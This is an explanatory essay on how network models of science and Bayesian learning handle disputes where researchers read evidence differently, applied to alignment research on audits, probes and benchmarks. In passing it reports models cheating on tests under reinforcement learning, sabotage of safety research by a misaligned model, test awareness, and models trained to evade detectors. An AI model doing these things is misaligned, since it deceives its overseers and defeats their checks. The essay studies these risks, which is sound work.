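# Disagreement over whether an alignment method works, and the observable-payoff assumption in network models of science

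## How network models of science work and what they assume about results

Network models of science are mathematical models of how a group of researchers comes to agree on one of several competing methods or theories. Each researcher is a point in a network, and lines connect researchers who see each other's results. The modeller simulates many rounds of research, usually on a computer, and records whether the group agrees, how long that takes and how often it agrees on the right answer. Philosophers now use a version that economists built to model farmers, doctors and shoppers. *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dates its arrival in philosophy to 2007 and lists many uses since, including studies of industry's influence on medicine and of polarization among scientists.

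The standard models simplify science by assuming that a method either succeeds or fails each time someone tries it, and they treat that result as the payoff. They also assume that people see the payoff of each trial, that they all read it the same way, and that it measures what they all care about. This observable-payoff assumption is close enough to the truth in some fields, but it fits AI alignment poorly. Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and they disagree about what sort of result would show that they had found one.

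### The bandit model

The basic model is called a bandit problem, after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler faces two machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. He can learn about a machine only by playing it, and every play on the worse machine costs him money. In *Learning from Neighbours*, Bala and Goyal (1998) placed many such decision-makers in a network, where each learns from their neighbours' experience as well as their own. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Zollman (2007) recast the gamblers as scientists and the machines as research methods.

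Each researcher starts each round with a belief about how well each method works. She picks the method she thinks is better, uses it a fixed number of times and counts the successes. She and her neighbours share their counts, and everyone revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence. In the basic model, nobody uses a method she thinks is worse just to learn more about it, so new evidence about a method appears only while somebody thinks it is the better one.

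In the 2007 version the researchers consider only two possibilities, that the new method is slightly better than the old one or slightly worse. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, also describe a version from 2010 in which Zollman let them consider every success rate from 0 to 1. A researcher's belief is then a beta distribution, a curve over all those rates whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, suggest thinking of a as the successes she has seen so far and b as the failures. Her estimate of the success rate is a / (a + b). After n more trials with s successes, a becomes a + s, b becomes b + n − s, and her estimate becomes

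(a + s) / (a + b + n)

Someone who starts with a = 3 and b = 2 expects the method to work 60 per cent of the time. If she then sees four successes in ten trials, her estimate drops to 7/15, or 47 per cent.

An invented example shows how a sensible group can go wrong. Ana, Ben and Carla are deciding whether to replace an old method with a new one. They all know from long experience that the old one works half the time. The new one works 55 per cent of the time, but they don't know this. Ana and Ben start out optimistic about it and try it ten times each, while Carla stays with the old method. Twenty trials would produce eleven successes on average, but Ana gets three and Ben gets five.

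| Researcher | Starting a and b | Starting estimate for the new method | Estimate if all three share results | Estimate if Ana and Ben talk only to Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3, 2 | 0.60 | 11/25 = 0.44 | 6/15 = 0.40 |
| Ben | 3, 1 | 0.75 | 11/24 = 0.46 | 8/14 = 0.57 |
| Carla | 2, 3 | 0.40 | 10/25 = 0.40 | 10/25 = 0.40 |

If all three share their results, every estimate falls below 0.5 and they all return to the old method. Working with the old method teaches them nothing about the new one, so their estimates never recover and the group stays with the worse method, even though each member reasoned correctly from all the available evidence. If Ana and Ben instead talk only to Carla, Ben sees no result worse than his own five successes and continues with the new method. His later results can persuade Carla to use it, and her results can then persuade Ana to return to it.

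With full sharing, everyone gives up at once if the twenty trials produce eight or fewer successes, which happens about 13 per cent of the time. In the sparser network, Ana and Ben each need a bad enough run of their own, and both have one in the same round less than 3 per cent of the time.

### The less-is-more effect and its limits

*Learning from Neighbors*, an earlier working paper by Bala and Goyal (1996), describes an extreme case of this. Each person in an infinite line observes the person on either side, and everybody also observes the same five people, the "Royal Family". If all five try the new method once and fail, everyone sees five failures against at most three successes, their own and their two neighbours'. If they began only moderately optimistic, they all abandon the method. When the method works 60 per cent of the time, the chance that all five fail is 0.4 to the fifth power,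 about 1 per cent, and even infinitely many trials by other people don't reduce it. Without the Royal Family, the population finds the better method with certainty.

Zollman tested whether the same thing happens in small groups by comparing three networks: a ring, where everyone has two neighbours; a wheel, where one person at the hub also sees and is seen by everyone; and a complete network, where everyone sees everyone. Over 10,000 simulated histories for each, the ring settled on the better method most often. The complete network did so least often but was by far the fastest to settle. He then simulated every possible network of up to six people and found that groups with fewer of the possible links settled on the better method more often. Part of the reason is that when only one person in a complete network of six was still using the better method, the chance that nobody would be using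 it a round later was almost three times as high as in the most reliable network of that size.

This is the less-is-more effect: in some models, communities are more likely to reach the right answer when they share results less often. Sparse contact helps because it keeps both methods in use long enough for luck to even out, a period philosophers call transient diversity. Stubbornness can have the same effect. If Ana had started with a = 300 and b = 200, she would have held the same 60 per cent estimate far more firmly, and the twenty results would have moved her only to 59 per cent. But a group that is both stubborn and poorly connected may stay split for so long that it never adopts the better method.

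Zollman thought that the ranking of the three networks would hold however much the methods differed in success rate. Rosenstock and colleagues reran his simulations over a much wider range of settings and found that, for most of them, the differences between the networks were too small to detect. Zollman had used success rates of 0.5 and 0.501, which are very hard to tell apart. With ten researchers each making 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. Larger groups and larger batches of trials also shrank it. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, researchers in the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12 per cent of runs, and those in the ring reached it in every run. However, the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared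 with 20 for the complete network.

The effect therefore occurs in hard problems, where few people work with small batches of data on methods that are nearly as good as each other. Rosenstock and colleagues never found it reversed in these models. It does reverse in a different model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, which *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* also covers. In that model, researchers occasionally try the method they think is worse, and once they do so often enough, complete networks do better than rings. This makes sense if limited communication helps by preserving diversity, since researchers who explore on their own don't need it to keep a method in use. Rosenstock and colleagues, who are sceptical about restricting communication, accept that transient diversity is valuable in all the models they discuss. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, now calls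 the relation between network structure and belief quite complex.

Alignment may be a hard problem in this sense, since few organisations can train the largest AI models and each trial is expensive. But the difficulty also depends on how much better one method is than another, and nobody can measure that without first deciding what to count as a success.

### What counts as success for an alignment method

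In medicine, successes are often easy to count. Weatherall and O'Connor use the case of Ignaz Semmelweis, who made student doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in 1847. In their model, the payoff is a patient's survival. Semmelweis's colleagues rejected handwashing, but they had little room to disagree about which patients had died.

An alignment method is a technique meant to make an AI system behave as its developers intend, or to check that it does. A familiar example is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. One trial of such a method consists of training a model with it and looking at the outcome. Alignment researchers disagree about which outcomes to look at, and three success criteria come up most often.

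The simplest measure of whether an alignment method works is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule. A developer might give a model 1,000 harmful requests and find that it refuses 700 of them before training and 980 after. Such scores are easy to produce and compare, but they cover only the situations the benchmark's designers thought to include.

Another criterion is that nobody has caught the model misbehaving. Researchers usually check this with a behavioural audit, an open-ended investigation in which auditors invent scenarios, follow up anything odd and try to provoke bad conduct. They might put the model in charge of a fictional company's email for a few hundred simulated days, give it many chances to deceive its managers, and find that it takes none. How strong this evidence is depends on how hard the auditors looked and whether the model could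 tell it was being tested.

Other researchers want confirmation from interpretability, the study of the computations by which a model arrives at its output. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers on the way to an answer, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to estimate from those numbers whether the model is treating a statement as true or false. Before alignment training, the probe might often classify a statement as false when the model's answer presents it as true. If that mismatch disappears after training, someone who trusts the probe will count this as a success, but someone who doesn't will wonder whether the training removed the dishonesty or just changed the numbers the probe uses.

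Suppose one newly trained model refuses 980 of the 1,000 requests and passes the audit, but the probe still finds mismatches. Ana judges by benchmarks, Ben by audits and Carla by internals. All three have the same data, but Ana and Ben add one to a while Carla adds one to b.

### Where the assumption enters the update rule

The beta formula hides what has gone wrong, because s stands for several things at once. Bala and Goyal wrote the model in a more general form that separates them. A researcher takes an action x, such as using a particular method, and observes an outcome y. How likely that outcome is depends on the unknown state of the world θ, for instance on whether the method really is better, and they write this probability as φ(y; x, θ). The outcome also brings a reward, r(x, y). After each round,

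new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × φ(y₁; x₁, θ) × φ(y₂; x₂, θ) × …

with one factor for every result that the researcher sees, her own included. (The sign ∝ means "in proportion to"; she then rescales her beliefs so that they add up to one.) For the next round she chooses the action with the highest expected reward, which she works out by averaging r(x, y) over the outcomes and states she thinks possible. The assumption therefore sits in three places. The y's have to be visible, φ has to be the same function for everybody, and so does r.

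Zollman recognised that learning in his model depends on observing payoffs, but he thought this mattered little. He argued that payoffs just stand for experimental results, and that scientists in the model behave the same whether they want the most effective theory or the true one. That is right for a community whose members agree on which of these they want and can recognise it in the data, but the argument doesn't cover communities where either condition fails.

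If people notice only a fraction d of a method's failures and record the rest as successes, their estimate of its success rate settles at 1 − d(1 − p), where p is the true rate. A method that works 55 per cent of the time and whose failures are all noticed gets an estimate of 0.55, while one that works 50 per cent of the time but has half its failures missed gets 0.75. Training that makes misbehaviour harder to find can therefore be rated above training that makes it rarer, and further trials only make everyone surer of the wrong ranking. Rearranging the network does not help, because everyone is passing on the same faulty count.

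People may also see different parts of the outcome. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated the eighteenth-century dispute over whether burning things release a substance called phlogiston or take up oxygen. Eight simulated scientists observed how much gas a burning solid took up, and eight observed how its mass changed. They told one another what values each theory implied, but not which theory they favoured. The gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers oxygen, and the two groups kept disagreeing while they communicated. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups favoured oxygen. Unlike in a bandit problem, nobody in this simulation chooses which theory to test, but the result suggests that talking to colleagues does not always make up for evidence one can't see.

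The second place is φ, the reading of a result. In an example of Zollman's, four medical researchers give probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment is better than the old one. The two above 0.5 test it, and both get a disappointing result. All four agree that such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. The ratio of these two numbers, the likelihood ratio, measures the result's diagnostic value, which is how strongly it favours one hypothesis over the other. After both results, the four probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are now below 0.5, so no one tests the treatment any more. But if the most optimistic researcher thinks the tests are so crude that a disappointing result is equally likely whether the treatment is better or worse, her likelihood ratio is 1. She stays at 0.66 and goes on testing, and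 no amount of the same kind of data will change her mind.

Clean audits can easily lead to this kind of disagreement. Ben might think that a safe model passes an audit 95 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 20 per cent of the time. If he starts at even odds, one clean audit raises his confidence that the model is safe to 83 per cent. Carla might agree about safe models but think that an unsafe one would recognise the test and pass 90 per cent of the time. If she also starts at even odds, the same audit raises her confidence to only 51 per cent.

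The reward r enters later, when researchers choose what to do next. Two people can agree on every probability and still pick different methods because they want different things. Bala and Goyal assumed that everyone has the same preferences, and their main result about agreement depends on this. They proved that in a connected network, where information can travel from anyone to anyone else through some chain of neighbours, everybody ends up with the same payoff in the long run. The idea behind the proof is that if I can watch you, I can't do worse than you for ever, because I would learn your method's payoff and adopt the method myself. The same reasoning applies along every chain of neighbours, so everyone must do equally well. This works only if a method that gives you a high payoff would also give me one.

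In a footnote, Bala and Goyal report that their results still hold when people's tastes differ, provided that those who share a taste form a connected network among themselves. Each group can then settle on the method that suits it, so a field might keep using several methods indefinitely without anyone being mistaken. But when Weatherall and O'Connor added a payoff for doing what one's neighbours do, some of their simulated communities split permanently in belief as well as in practice.

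It can be hard for an observer to tell whether two people differ over φ or over r. Ana, who judges methods by benchmarks, may think that refusing harmful requests is good evidence of how a model will behave in general, or she may just need refusals for a product that ships next month. One way to find out is to ask whether she and Carla would still choose different methods if both knew everything the model would ever do. If they would, further testing will not resolve their disagreement.

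## What alignment researchers say would show that a method works

Ana, Ben and Carla are invented, but researchers describe the same problem in their own field. In August 2025 Sam Marks, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that alignment researchers do not know what they are doing "or how to tell if it's working". *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) compares them with people in other parts of machine learning. People who design model architectures try to make models better at predicting text for a given amount of computing power, and people who work on efficiency try to make them run faster. Both groups can name the measure they want to improve, and their colleagues agree that improving it is progress.

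Marks wrote a dialogue to show how differently an alignment researcher talks. Bob keeps guessing what Alice, the researcher, does for work. He suggests that she stops users from tricking models into breaking their rules, or trains models not to flatter people or cheat on coding tasks. Alice says each guess is close but not quite right. She would welcome a method that stopped the cheating but not the flattery, but she couldn't call it real progress without knowing how it worked. In the bandit model's terms, she has seen the outcome of a trial but doesn't know whether to add one to a or to b.

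According to Marks, this leaves new researchers unsure what to work on, and the field defers to a few leading figures who disagree with each other. By default, the only feedback a project gets is how well people receive the paper. In a network model where colleagues' approval stands in for the payoff, researchers learn what their neighbours like, so their eventual agreement is weak evidence about whether the method works.

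### The argument over a shared metric

Marks proposed a remedy for one part of the field, alignment auditing, which investigates models for hidden faults. He argued that researchers there should build tools that raise the success rate of an auditing agent, an AI system that does the investigating, on a standard set of test models. In most of these tests, developers plant a flaw in a model and see whether the agent finds it. Everyone would then record the same successes and failures. Marks claimed only that this measure had "the right shape". Only one good test of open-ended auditing existed at the time, and he saw a "huge risk" that researchers who relied on planted flaws would build tools that worked only on those.

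The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that "Numbers-Go-Up Science" was an oxymoron. He argued that great advances bring new concepts, and that metrics built for the old concepts can't measure those advances. Nobody could have listed in advance the problems in biology that Darwin's theory would solve. If physicists after Galileo had picked numbers to improve, they would have missed most of what followed, because they had no idea which numbers mattered. Ngo thinks that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people, and that any metric for misalignment is likely to be bad. He considered most of the symptoms on Marks's list healthy. He thought new researchers should be unsure what to do in a confusing field, and he was happy for them to disagree and pursue different bets.

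Marks agreed that bad metrics were worse than none. He said he was defending one particular metric, which he had reached after several technical advances, rather than calling for metrics in general. He wrote that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to prove an insight. His example was the atomic physicists who, in 1945, caused a bigger explosion per gram than their predecessors would have thought possible. He added that if Ngo thought auditing success was a poor measure, Ngo should say what was wrong with it.

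Fabien Roger, another participant in the discussion, expected a given technique to work either almost always or almost never against a given planted flaw, so a tool that raised an agent's success rate from 50 to 60 per cent would matter little. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, feared that the test models would differ too much from the systems that worry him most. Current models are bad at concealing secret aims, so simply provoking them works well, but he does not expect this to last.

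Greenblatt's doubt seems more damaging to the proposal than Ngo's historical cases. Those cases show that a metric can miss a great discovery, but not that this one would mislead anybody. If Greenblatt is right, everyone using the shared metric would be measuring the same wrong thing, and researchers could quickly settle on tools that catch only clumsy models. Ngo's objection applies most strongly to theoretical work. In an essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes empirical studies, which he thinks people can evaluate much as they evaluate normal science, from conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about it. He adds that people already disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

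### What surveys have asked

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked alignment researchers directly what result would convince them that a method works. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) came fairly close in *Expert Survey*. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security research, and the 53 who took part each chose areas they knew. Respondents rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, that solving an area's core problems "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm", meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They also said whether $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". The survey included an open question about which indicators would best measure progress in the area.

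The ratings suggest that researchers want better measures. "Evaluation methodology and metrics" averaged 4.14 for importance and 4.20 for tractability, and only one other area had less disagreement among its raters. Raters disagreed most about how to implement safety mechanisms. These results fit Marks's diagnosis, but few areas had more than a handful of raters, and researchers can all want better measures without agreeing on what to measure.

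Another poll was almost explicitly about diagnostic value. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, included the statement "Benchmarks will become useless due to eval awareness" in its *Community polls on alignment controversies II* (2026). "Useless" meant that the results should no longer count as evidence of how models behave outside tests. One commenter complained that his answer could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending on how many benchmarks the statement covered and how useless they had to be.

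CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* (2026) reports that 84 per cent of online voters agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. A panel of 14 invited researchers was split, with an average of +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. Neither group represents alignment researchers well. Anybody on the Effective Altruism Forum could vote, and a critic there pointed out that about half the panel worked mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme future suffering.

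An older survey, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (2024), reports that alignment researchers accurately predicted their colleagues' views of the main research directions, even though they did not think the field was on track. Sharing levels of support ended the disagreement in the phlogiston simulation. But alignment researchers already seem to know roughly what their colleagues support, so a lack of that knowledge is less likely to explain their disagreement.

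### What goes into the record

Two position papers from 2026 give reasons to doubt that alignment researchers have an agreed count of successes to share.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined studies of deception, scheming and other failures that researchers describe in human terms. Such studies often use a second language model to judge which responses are misaligned. When the team rescored identical responses with different judges and thresholds, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. Differences between published percentages may therefore come from the judges and thresholds rather than the models being tested.

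The team also trained a small model on harmless text about unpopular tastes in art and design, and the judge still marked 5.88 per cent of its coherent responses as misaligned. A model trained on harmful text would have to show a rate well above that before researchers could attribute its misalignment to the harmful content. Two published deception probes made similar errors when the team tested them on honest material that looked suspicious, often flagging sarcasm, or a translator repeating someone else's lie, as deceptive. These errors mostly make models look worse than they are, while the missed failures in the earlier formula make them look better. A method's record can contain both kinds of error, and they need not cancel out.

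Gupta and colleagues want researchers to say which of three kinds of claim their evidence supports. Behavioural evidence shows that a model does something in a particular setting. Functional evidence shows that this behaviour reliably leads to harm. Causal evidence shows why the behaviour happens, and usually comes from changing the suspected cause and seeing whether the behaviour changes. A claim about a model's intentions needs causal evidence, but behavioural evidence can be enough to justify closer monitoring.

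Critics may say that this is too demanding when the danger is catastrophic, and that asking for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. The paper replies that people may act on weak evidence as long as they don't describe it as strong. This separates the interpretation of a result (φ) from the rewards of acting on it (r).

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, object that most tests leave out part of the outcome. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

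B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the software and instructions around it, and C is the setting in which people use it. Suppose two hospitals use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on the model's first answer, and the other makes it ask about the patient's allergies and current medicines before it answers. A test of M alone can't tell the two systems apart.

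Two outside coders checked 16 benchmarks for the team and found that none scored whether an answer helps the user verify it. The team then tested three models with four sets of instructions, collecting 180 transcripts. Instructions to support verification raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2, the maximum on the team's scale, but left GPT-4o's at 0.33. So an instruction that works on one model may not have the same effect on another.

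One objection is that laboratories can cheaply run and compare only tests of the model alone. The team accepts that these tests are useful, but replies that a score can be easy to compare without being valid for deployment. Their experiment supports this for the property they measured, but provides less evidence about whether a model would deceive its developers. They also accept that criteria drawn from other safety research would have produced a different audit.

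### Whether good behaviour so far is evidence

People can also agree on the record and draw different conclusions from it. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) that he thinks current models are pretty well aligned. If he had to choose, he would probably pick what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what the median human would want. A commenter replied that the model had come at most a millionth of the way to values as good as a human's.

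Hubinger is still very worried, because he thinks the good results come from the easy part of the problem. People could still check models' work by reading it, so nobody had yet had to oversee a system much smarter than themselves. Models had sometimes behaved well for the wrong reasons, but they were easy to catch because they wrote out their bad reasoning and staged scenarios exposed it. He worries most about long training on tasks such as running a business, because such training rewards gathering resources and influence. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20 to 25 per cent, and almost two years later he thought developers had barely begun such training.

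He did change his mind about whether training a model to predict text would, at large enough scale, produce a dangerous agent by itself. In 2024 he put the chance at 5 to 10 per cent, and he lowered it to between 1 and 5 per cent after developers built much larger models without this happening. So he counts good behaviour as evidence against theories that predicted trouble by now, but he gives it a likelihood ratio close to 1 against a theory that predicts trouble later, much as Carla did with the clean audit.

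His Anthropic colleague Jan Leike was more encouraged by the same period. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), whose subtitle adds that it "increasingly looks solvable", Leike recalls being nervous in early 2025 because models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks, were lying and cheating on tests. He wrote an internal memo about it that, he says, "didn't age well". Over the next months, Anthropic's models kept improving in automated audits, and some simple additions to their training nearly eliminated one kind of misconduct. Leike found the improvement informative because he had feared the opposite.

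He calls automated auditing very imperfect but the best measure available. He argues that little of the improvement probably comes from models having learned to spot the tests. When Anthropic removed some training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, the finished model was less suspicious and less misaligned.

Leike and Hubinger agree on a good deal. Leike says that the field is still working "on easy mode", and that once people can't follow what models do, improving a score will feel like working towards a target they can't see or fully trust. But he thinks humans only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to align a superintelligence. He thinks today's models are close enough to that for their good behaviour to be fairly direct evidence about such a model. Hubinger supports the same plan, but thinks some of the hard problems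 may appear before such a model is ready. A reader of Leike's essay objected that human scientists catch mistakes because separate groups make different ones, whereas thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, another alignment researcher, is more optimistic than either. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), he argued that models are already coming to do what their developers intend. In his profile on the MATS research programme's website, he gives a reason that anyone can check: "Have you talked to them? They're really nice." In his reply to Hubinger, he argued that the hard part of the problem had been tested, because older theories predicted that advanced AI would look like ruthless optimization, and it doesn't. He also expects each generation of models to help align a slightly smarter one. Hubinger answered that the gap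 between generations may grow, and that a misaligned model could sabotage safety research and pass its aims on to its successor.

Garriga-Alonso then listed claims that would weaken his view if they were false. One was that if a model that seems aligned produces false safety research, it will leave traces in its written reasoning or internals. This claim is more useful than further argument because it specifies a result that both men would interpret the same way.

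### Evidence from inside the model

Hubinger wants evidence from models' internals mainly because he expects their behaviour to become less informative as they improve. He argues that a more capable model can act aligned more convincingly in a test, but is not clearly better at doing so without thinking about the act. He also has doubts about evidence from internals. Future models may use concepts that people find hard to interpret, and a developer who can detect misalignment may still not know how to remove it. Training a model until the detector stops firing could teach it to evade the detector.

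Greenblatt raised a different problem in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), using a hypothetical tool trained to read off what a model expects its actions to lead to. The tool reports that a proposed action would have terrible consequences and that this is probably no accident, but no human can see how, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that this would persuade a company to withdraw the model, however well supported the tool was, because people who have to take expensive action need to see behaviour they can understand.

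People who assign different likelihood ratios to the same result could reach very different estimates. Suppose Carla and her chief executive both think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and then a probe fires. Carla, who has worked with the probe for years, thinks it is 20 times as likely to fire on a misaligned model as on a safe one, so her estimate rises to 69 per cent. The executive, who has heard that probes also fire on sarcastic text, puts the ratio at 1.5 and ends up at 14 per cent. In the standard model, whoever learns from a trial also chooses the next method, but in a company these may be different people.

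Greenblatt still sees uses for evidence from a model's internals. It can help researchers find an input on which the model visibly misbehaves and test ways of removing misalignment. A company could also promise in advance to act if a detector fires. When a reader on the forum LessWrong suggested that internal and behavioural methods would eventually converge, Greenblatt replied that he had never called the internal ones useless. He therefore doesn't disagree much with Hubinger, who is asking how developers can find out whether their training worked, while Greenblatt is asking how they can convince others that it didn't. Greenblatt's claim is a guess about how people will react, and one reader took it as a challenge to interpretability researchers to explain their findings better.

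### Aims or evidence

Most of these people seem to want the same things, with some exceptions. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Two people could accept every measurement behind that statement and still disagree about how much misbehaviour is tolerable. The table shows whether full knowledge of the models' behaviour would settle each dispute.

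| Dispute | Where the observable-payoff assumption fails | Would full knowledge settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and Ngo on a shared metric | φ: whether audit scores track real progress | Mostly, though Ngo puts more weight on explanation |
| Gupta and colleagues on weak evidence | y and φ: what the judge records, and what it implies | Yes |
| Vishwarupe and colleagues on deployment | y: tests leave out the system and its users; partly r | Partly, since some people care more about users being able to check answers |
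| Hubinger, Leike and Garriga-Alonso on good results so far | φ: whether easy cases tell us about hard ones | Yes |
| Greenblatt on evidence from internals | φ: researchers and decision makers read it differently | Yes |
| How much alignment is enough | r: the cost of a failure | No |

Most of the disputes are thus about what the evidence shows. That ought to make them easier to resolve than disputes about aims, but the knowledge that would settle them may come late. Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso would probably agree after watching a few generations of models smarter than they are. By then developers will already have had to choose how to train those models, and if Hubinger is right, a wrong choice may be impossible to undo.

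## Models in which scientists read the same results differently

If most disputes over alignment methods are about what the evidence shows, more evidence ought to settle them. A 1954 argument by the statistician Leonard Savage supports this expectation. He argued that a Bayesian who gives the truth some probability will become certain of it after seeing enough informative signals. Two such people who see the same signals must therefore end up agreeing, however different their initial beliefs. Economists often use this result to justify models in which everyone starts with the same beliefs.

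The result depends on everyone knowing φ, the probability of each signal in each state of the world. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) proved in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that agreement can fail when people are even slightly unsure of φ.

### Why shared data should bring people together

Ana and Ben want to know whether a new training method works. Ana gives this a probability of one third and Ben two thirds. They will see the same long series of audits, each of which either comes back clean or finds a problem. Both know that 75 per cent of audits come back clean if the method works, and 25 per cent if it doesn't. A clean audit therefore triples the odds that the method works, and an audit that finds a problem divides them by three. If k out of n audits are clean, the odds change by a factor of

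3^(2k − n)

After 20 audits, 15 of them clean, this factor is 59,049. Both are then more than 99.99 per cent sure that the method works, so their initial beliefs hardly matter any more.

But suppose that 600 of the first 1,000 audits are clean. Ana and Ben would have expected about 750 if the method works and about 250 if it doesn't, so neither possibility fits. The formula still multiplies the odds by 3^200. They become practically certain that the method works and attribute the 150 missing clean audits to chance. They would do the same after a million audits if the proportion of clean ones stayed the same. Acemoglu and colleagues object that people in the standard model never question their assumptions about the evidence, however badly those assumptions fit it.

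In real life people do question their assumptions about what evidence shows. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a university president who has heard that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in it would count strongly in favour of a candidate for promotion, and five would count more. But if the candidate had 2,000, the president would start to doubt what she had heard. An auditor might similarly become suspicious of a model that never makes a mistake.

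### How slight doubt can leave a lasting disagreement

Ana and Ben now allow for the possibility that the audits are uninformative. Ana is 99 per cent sure that the share of clean audits will settle within half a percentage point of 76 per cent if the method works, and of 24 per cent if it doesn't. Ben is just as sure about 74 and 26 per cent. Each gives the remaining 1 per cent to the possibility that the audits are uninformative, in which case every share is equally likely, whether or not the method works. The table shows how confident they are that the method works after infinitely many audits.

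| Long-run share of clean audits | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 74% | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 33% | 67% |
| 26% | 33% | under 0.1% |
| 24% | under 0.1% | 67% |

If the share settles at 76 per cent, this is what Ana expected from a method that works, and her odds that it works rise by a factor of about 9,900. Ben expected 74 or 26 per cent, so he decides the audits are uninformative and returns to a probability of two thirds. Whatever the share is, at least one of them learns nothing, and their probabilities end up at least 33 percentage points apart.

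Before the first audit, Ana is 99 per cent sure that she will learn from the results whether the method works. She is equally sure that Ben won't, because he would dismiss the results she expects. Ben thinks the same about her. To expect agreement, each would also have to be confident that the other will learn the truth, and that confidence is much more fragile than confidence in one's own learning.

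Making the doubt smaller does not close the gap, as long as the ranges Ana and Ben expect don't overlap. They could each reserve one chance in a million instead of one in a hundred, and move their best guesses as close to 75 per cent as they like. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that doubt of this kind, however slight, can be added to any model in which people know φ, with the same effect.

Some kinds of slight doubt are harmless, though. Suppose Ana's best guess for the share of clean audits is p₁ if the method works and 1 − p₁ if it doesn't, and Ben's guesses are p₂ and 1 − p₂. Each surrounds these guesses with a curve f, which gives the relative probability of being wrong by a given amount, and a number m measures how tightly the curve hugs the guess. If the share turns out to be p₁, as Ana expects, it lies |p₁ − p₂| away from what Ben expected of a working method and p₁ + p₂ − 1 away from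 what he expected of a failing one. His likelihood ratio for failing over working is

f(m(p₁ + p₂ − 1)) / f(m|p₁ − p₂|)

Ben comes to agree with Ana if this ratio shrinks to zero as m grows, which means as both become surer of their guesses. Whether it does depends on the tails of the curve, which describe how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger.

If the guesses are 90 and 60 per cent, the two distances are 0.3 and 0.5. With a normal distribution, whose tails are thin, the ratio is already about 0.0003 when m is 10, so Ben is convinced too. With thick tails, where the probability falls only with the square of the distance, the ratio is (0.3/0.5)², or 0.36, however large m becomes. If both start at even odds, Ana ends up nearly certain and Ben stops at 74 per cent. In general, the two come to agree if the tails are thin (exponential), but a lasting gap remains if the tails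 are thick (polynomial) and their guesses differ. Thick tails are natural for someone who doesn't know her own margin of error, because a normal distribution whose spread is itself uncertain becomes thick-tailed. Few people could give a margin of error for how often a dangerous model would pass an audit.

Even a permanent gap can take a long time to open. After 100 audits, 75 of them clean, Ana and Ben from the table would both be more than 99 per cent sure that the method works. Ben changes his mind only when he can tell a clean share of 76 per cent from one of 74, which takes more than 10,000 audits. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that this middle period of agreement can be made arbitrarily long by making the doubt small enough. Slight doubt about φ will therefore rarely cause disagreement between people who have only a few dozen results, while substantial doubt can keep them in disagreement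 from the start.

### Agreeing on predictions but not on what they mean

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that people who agree on which events are possible will eventually make the same predictions. Ana and Ben's disagreement is consistent with this theorem, because they come to agree on how many future audits will be clean while still disagreeing about whether the method works.

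The same thing happens when people suspect the evidence is slanted but don't know by how much. *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Suen, 2025) adds an unknown bias to every signal. Averaging many signals removes the random errors but not the bias, so people learn only the sum of the truth and the bias.

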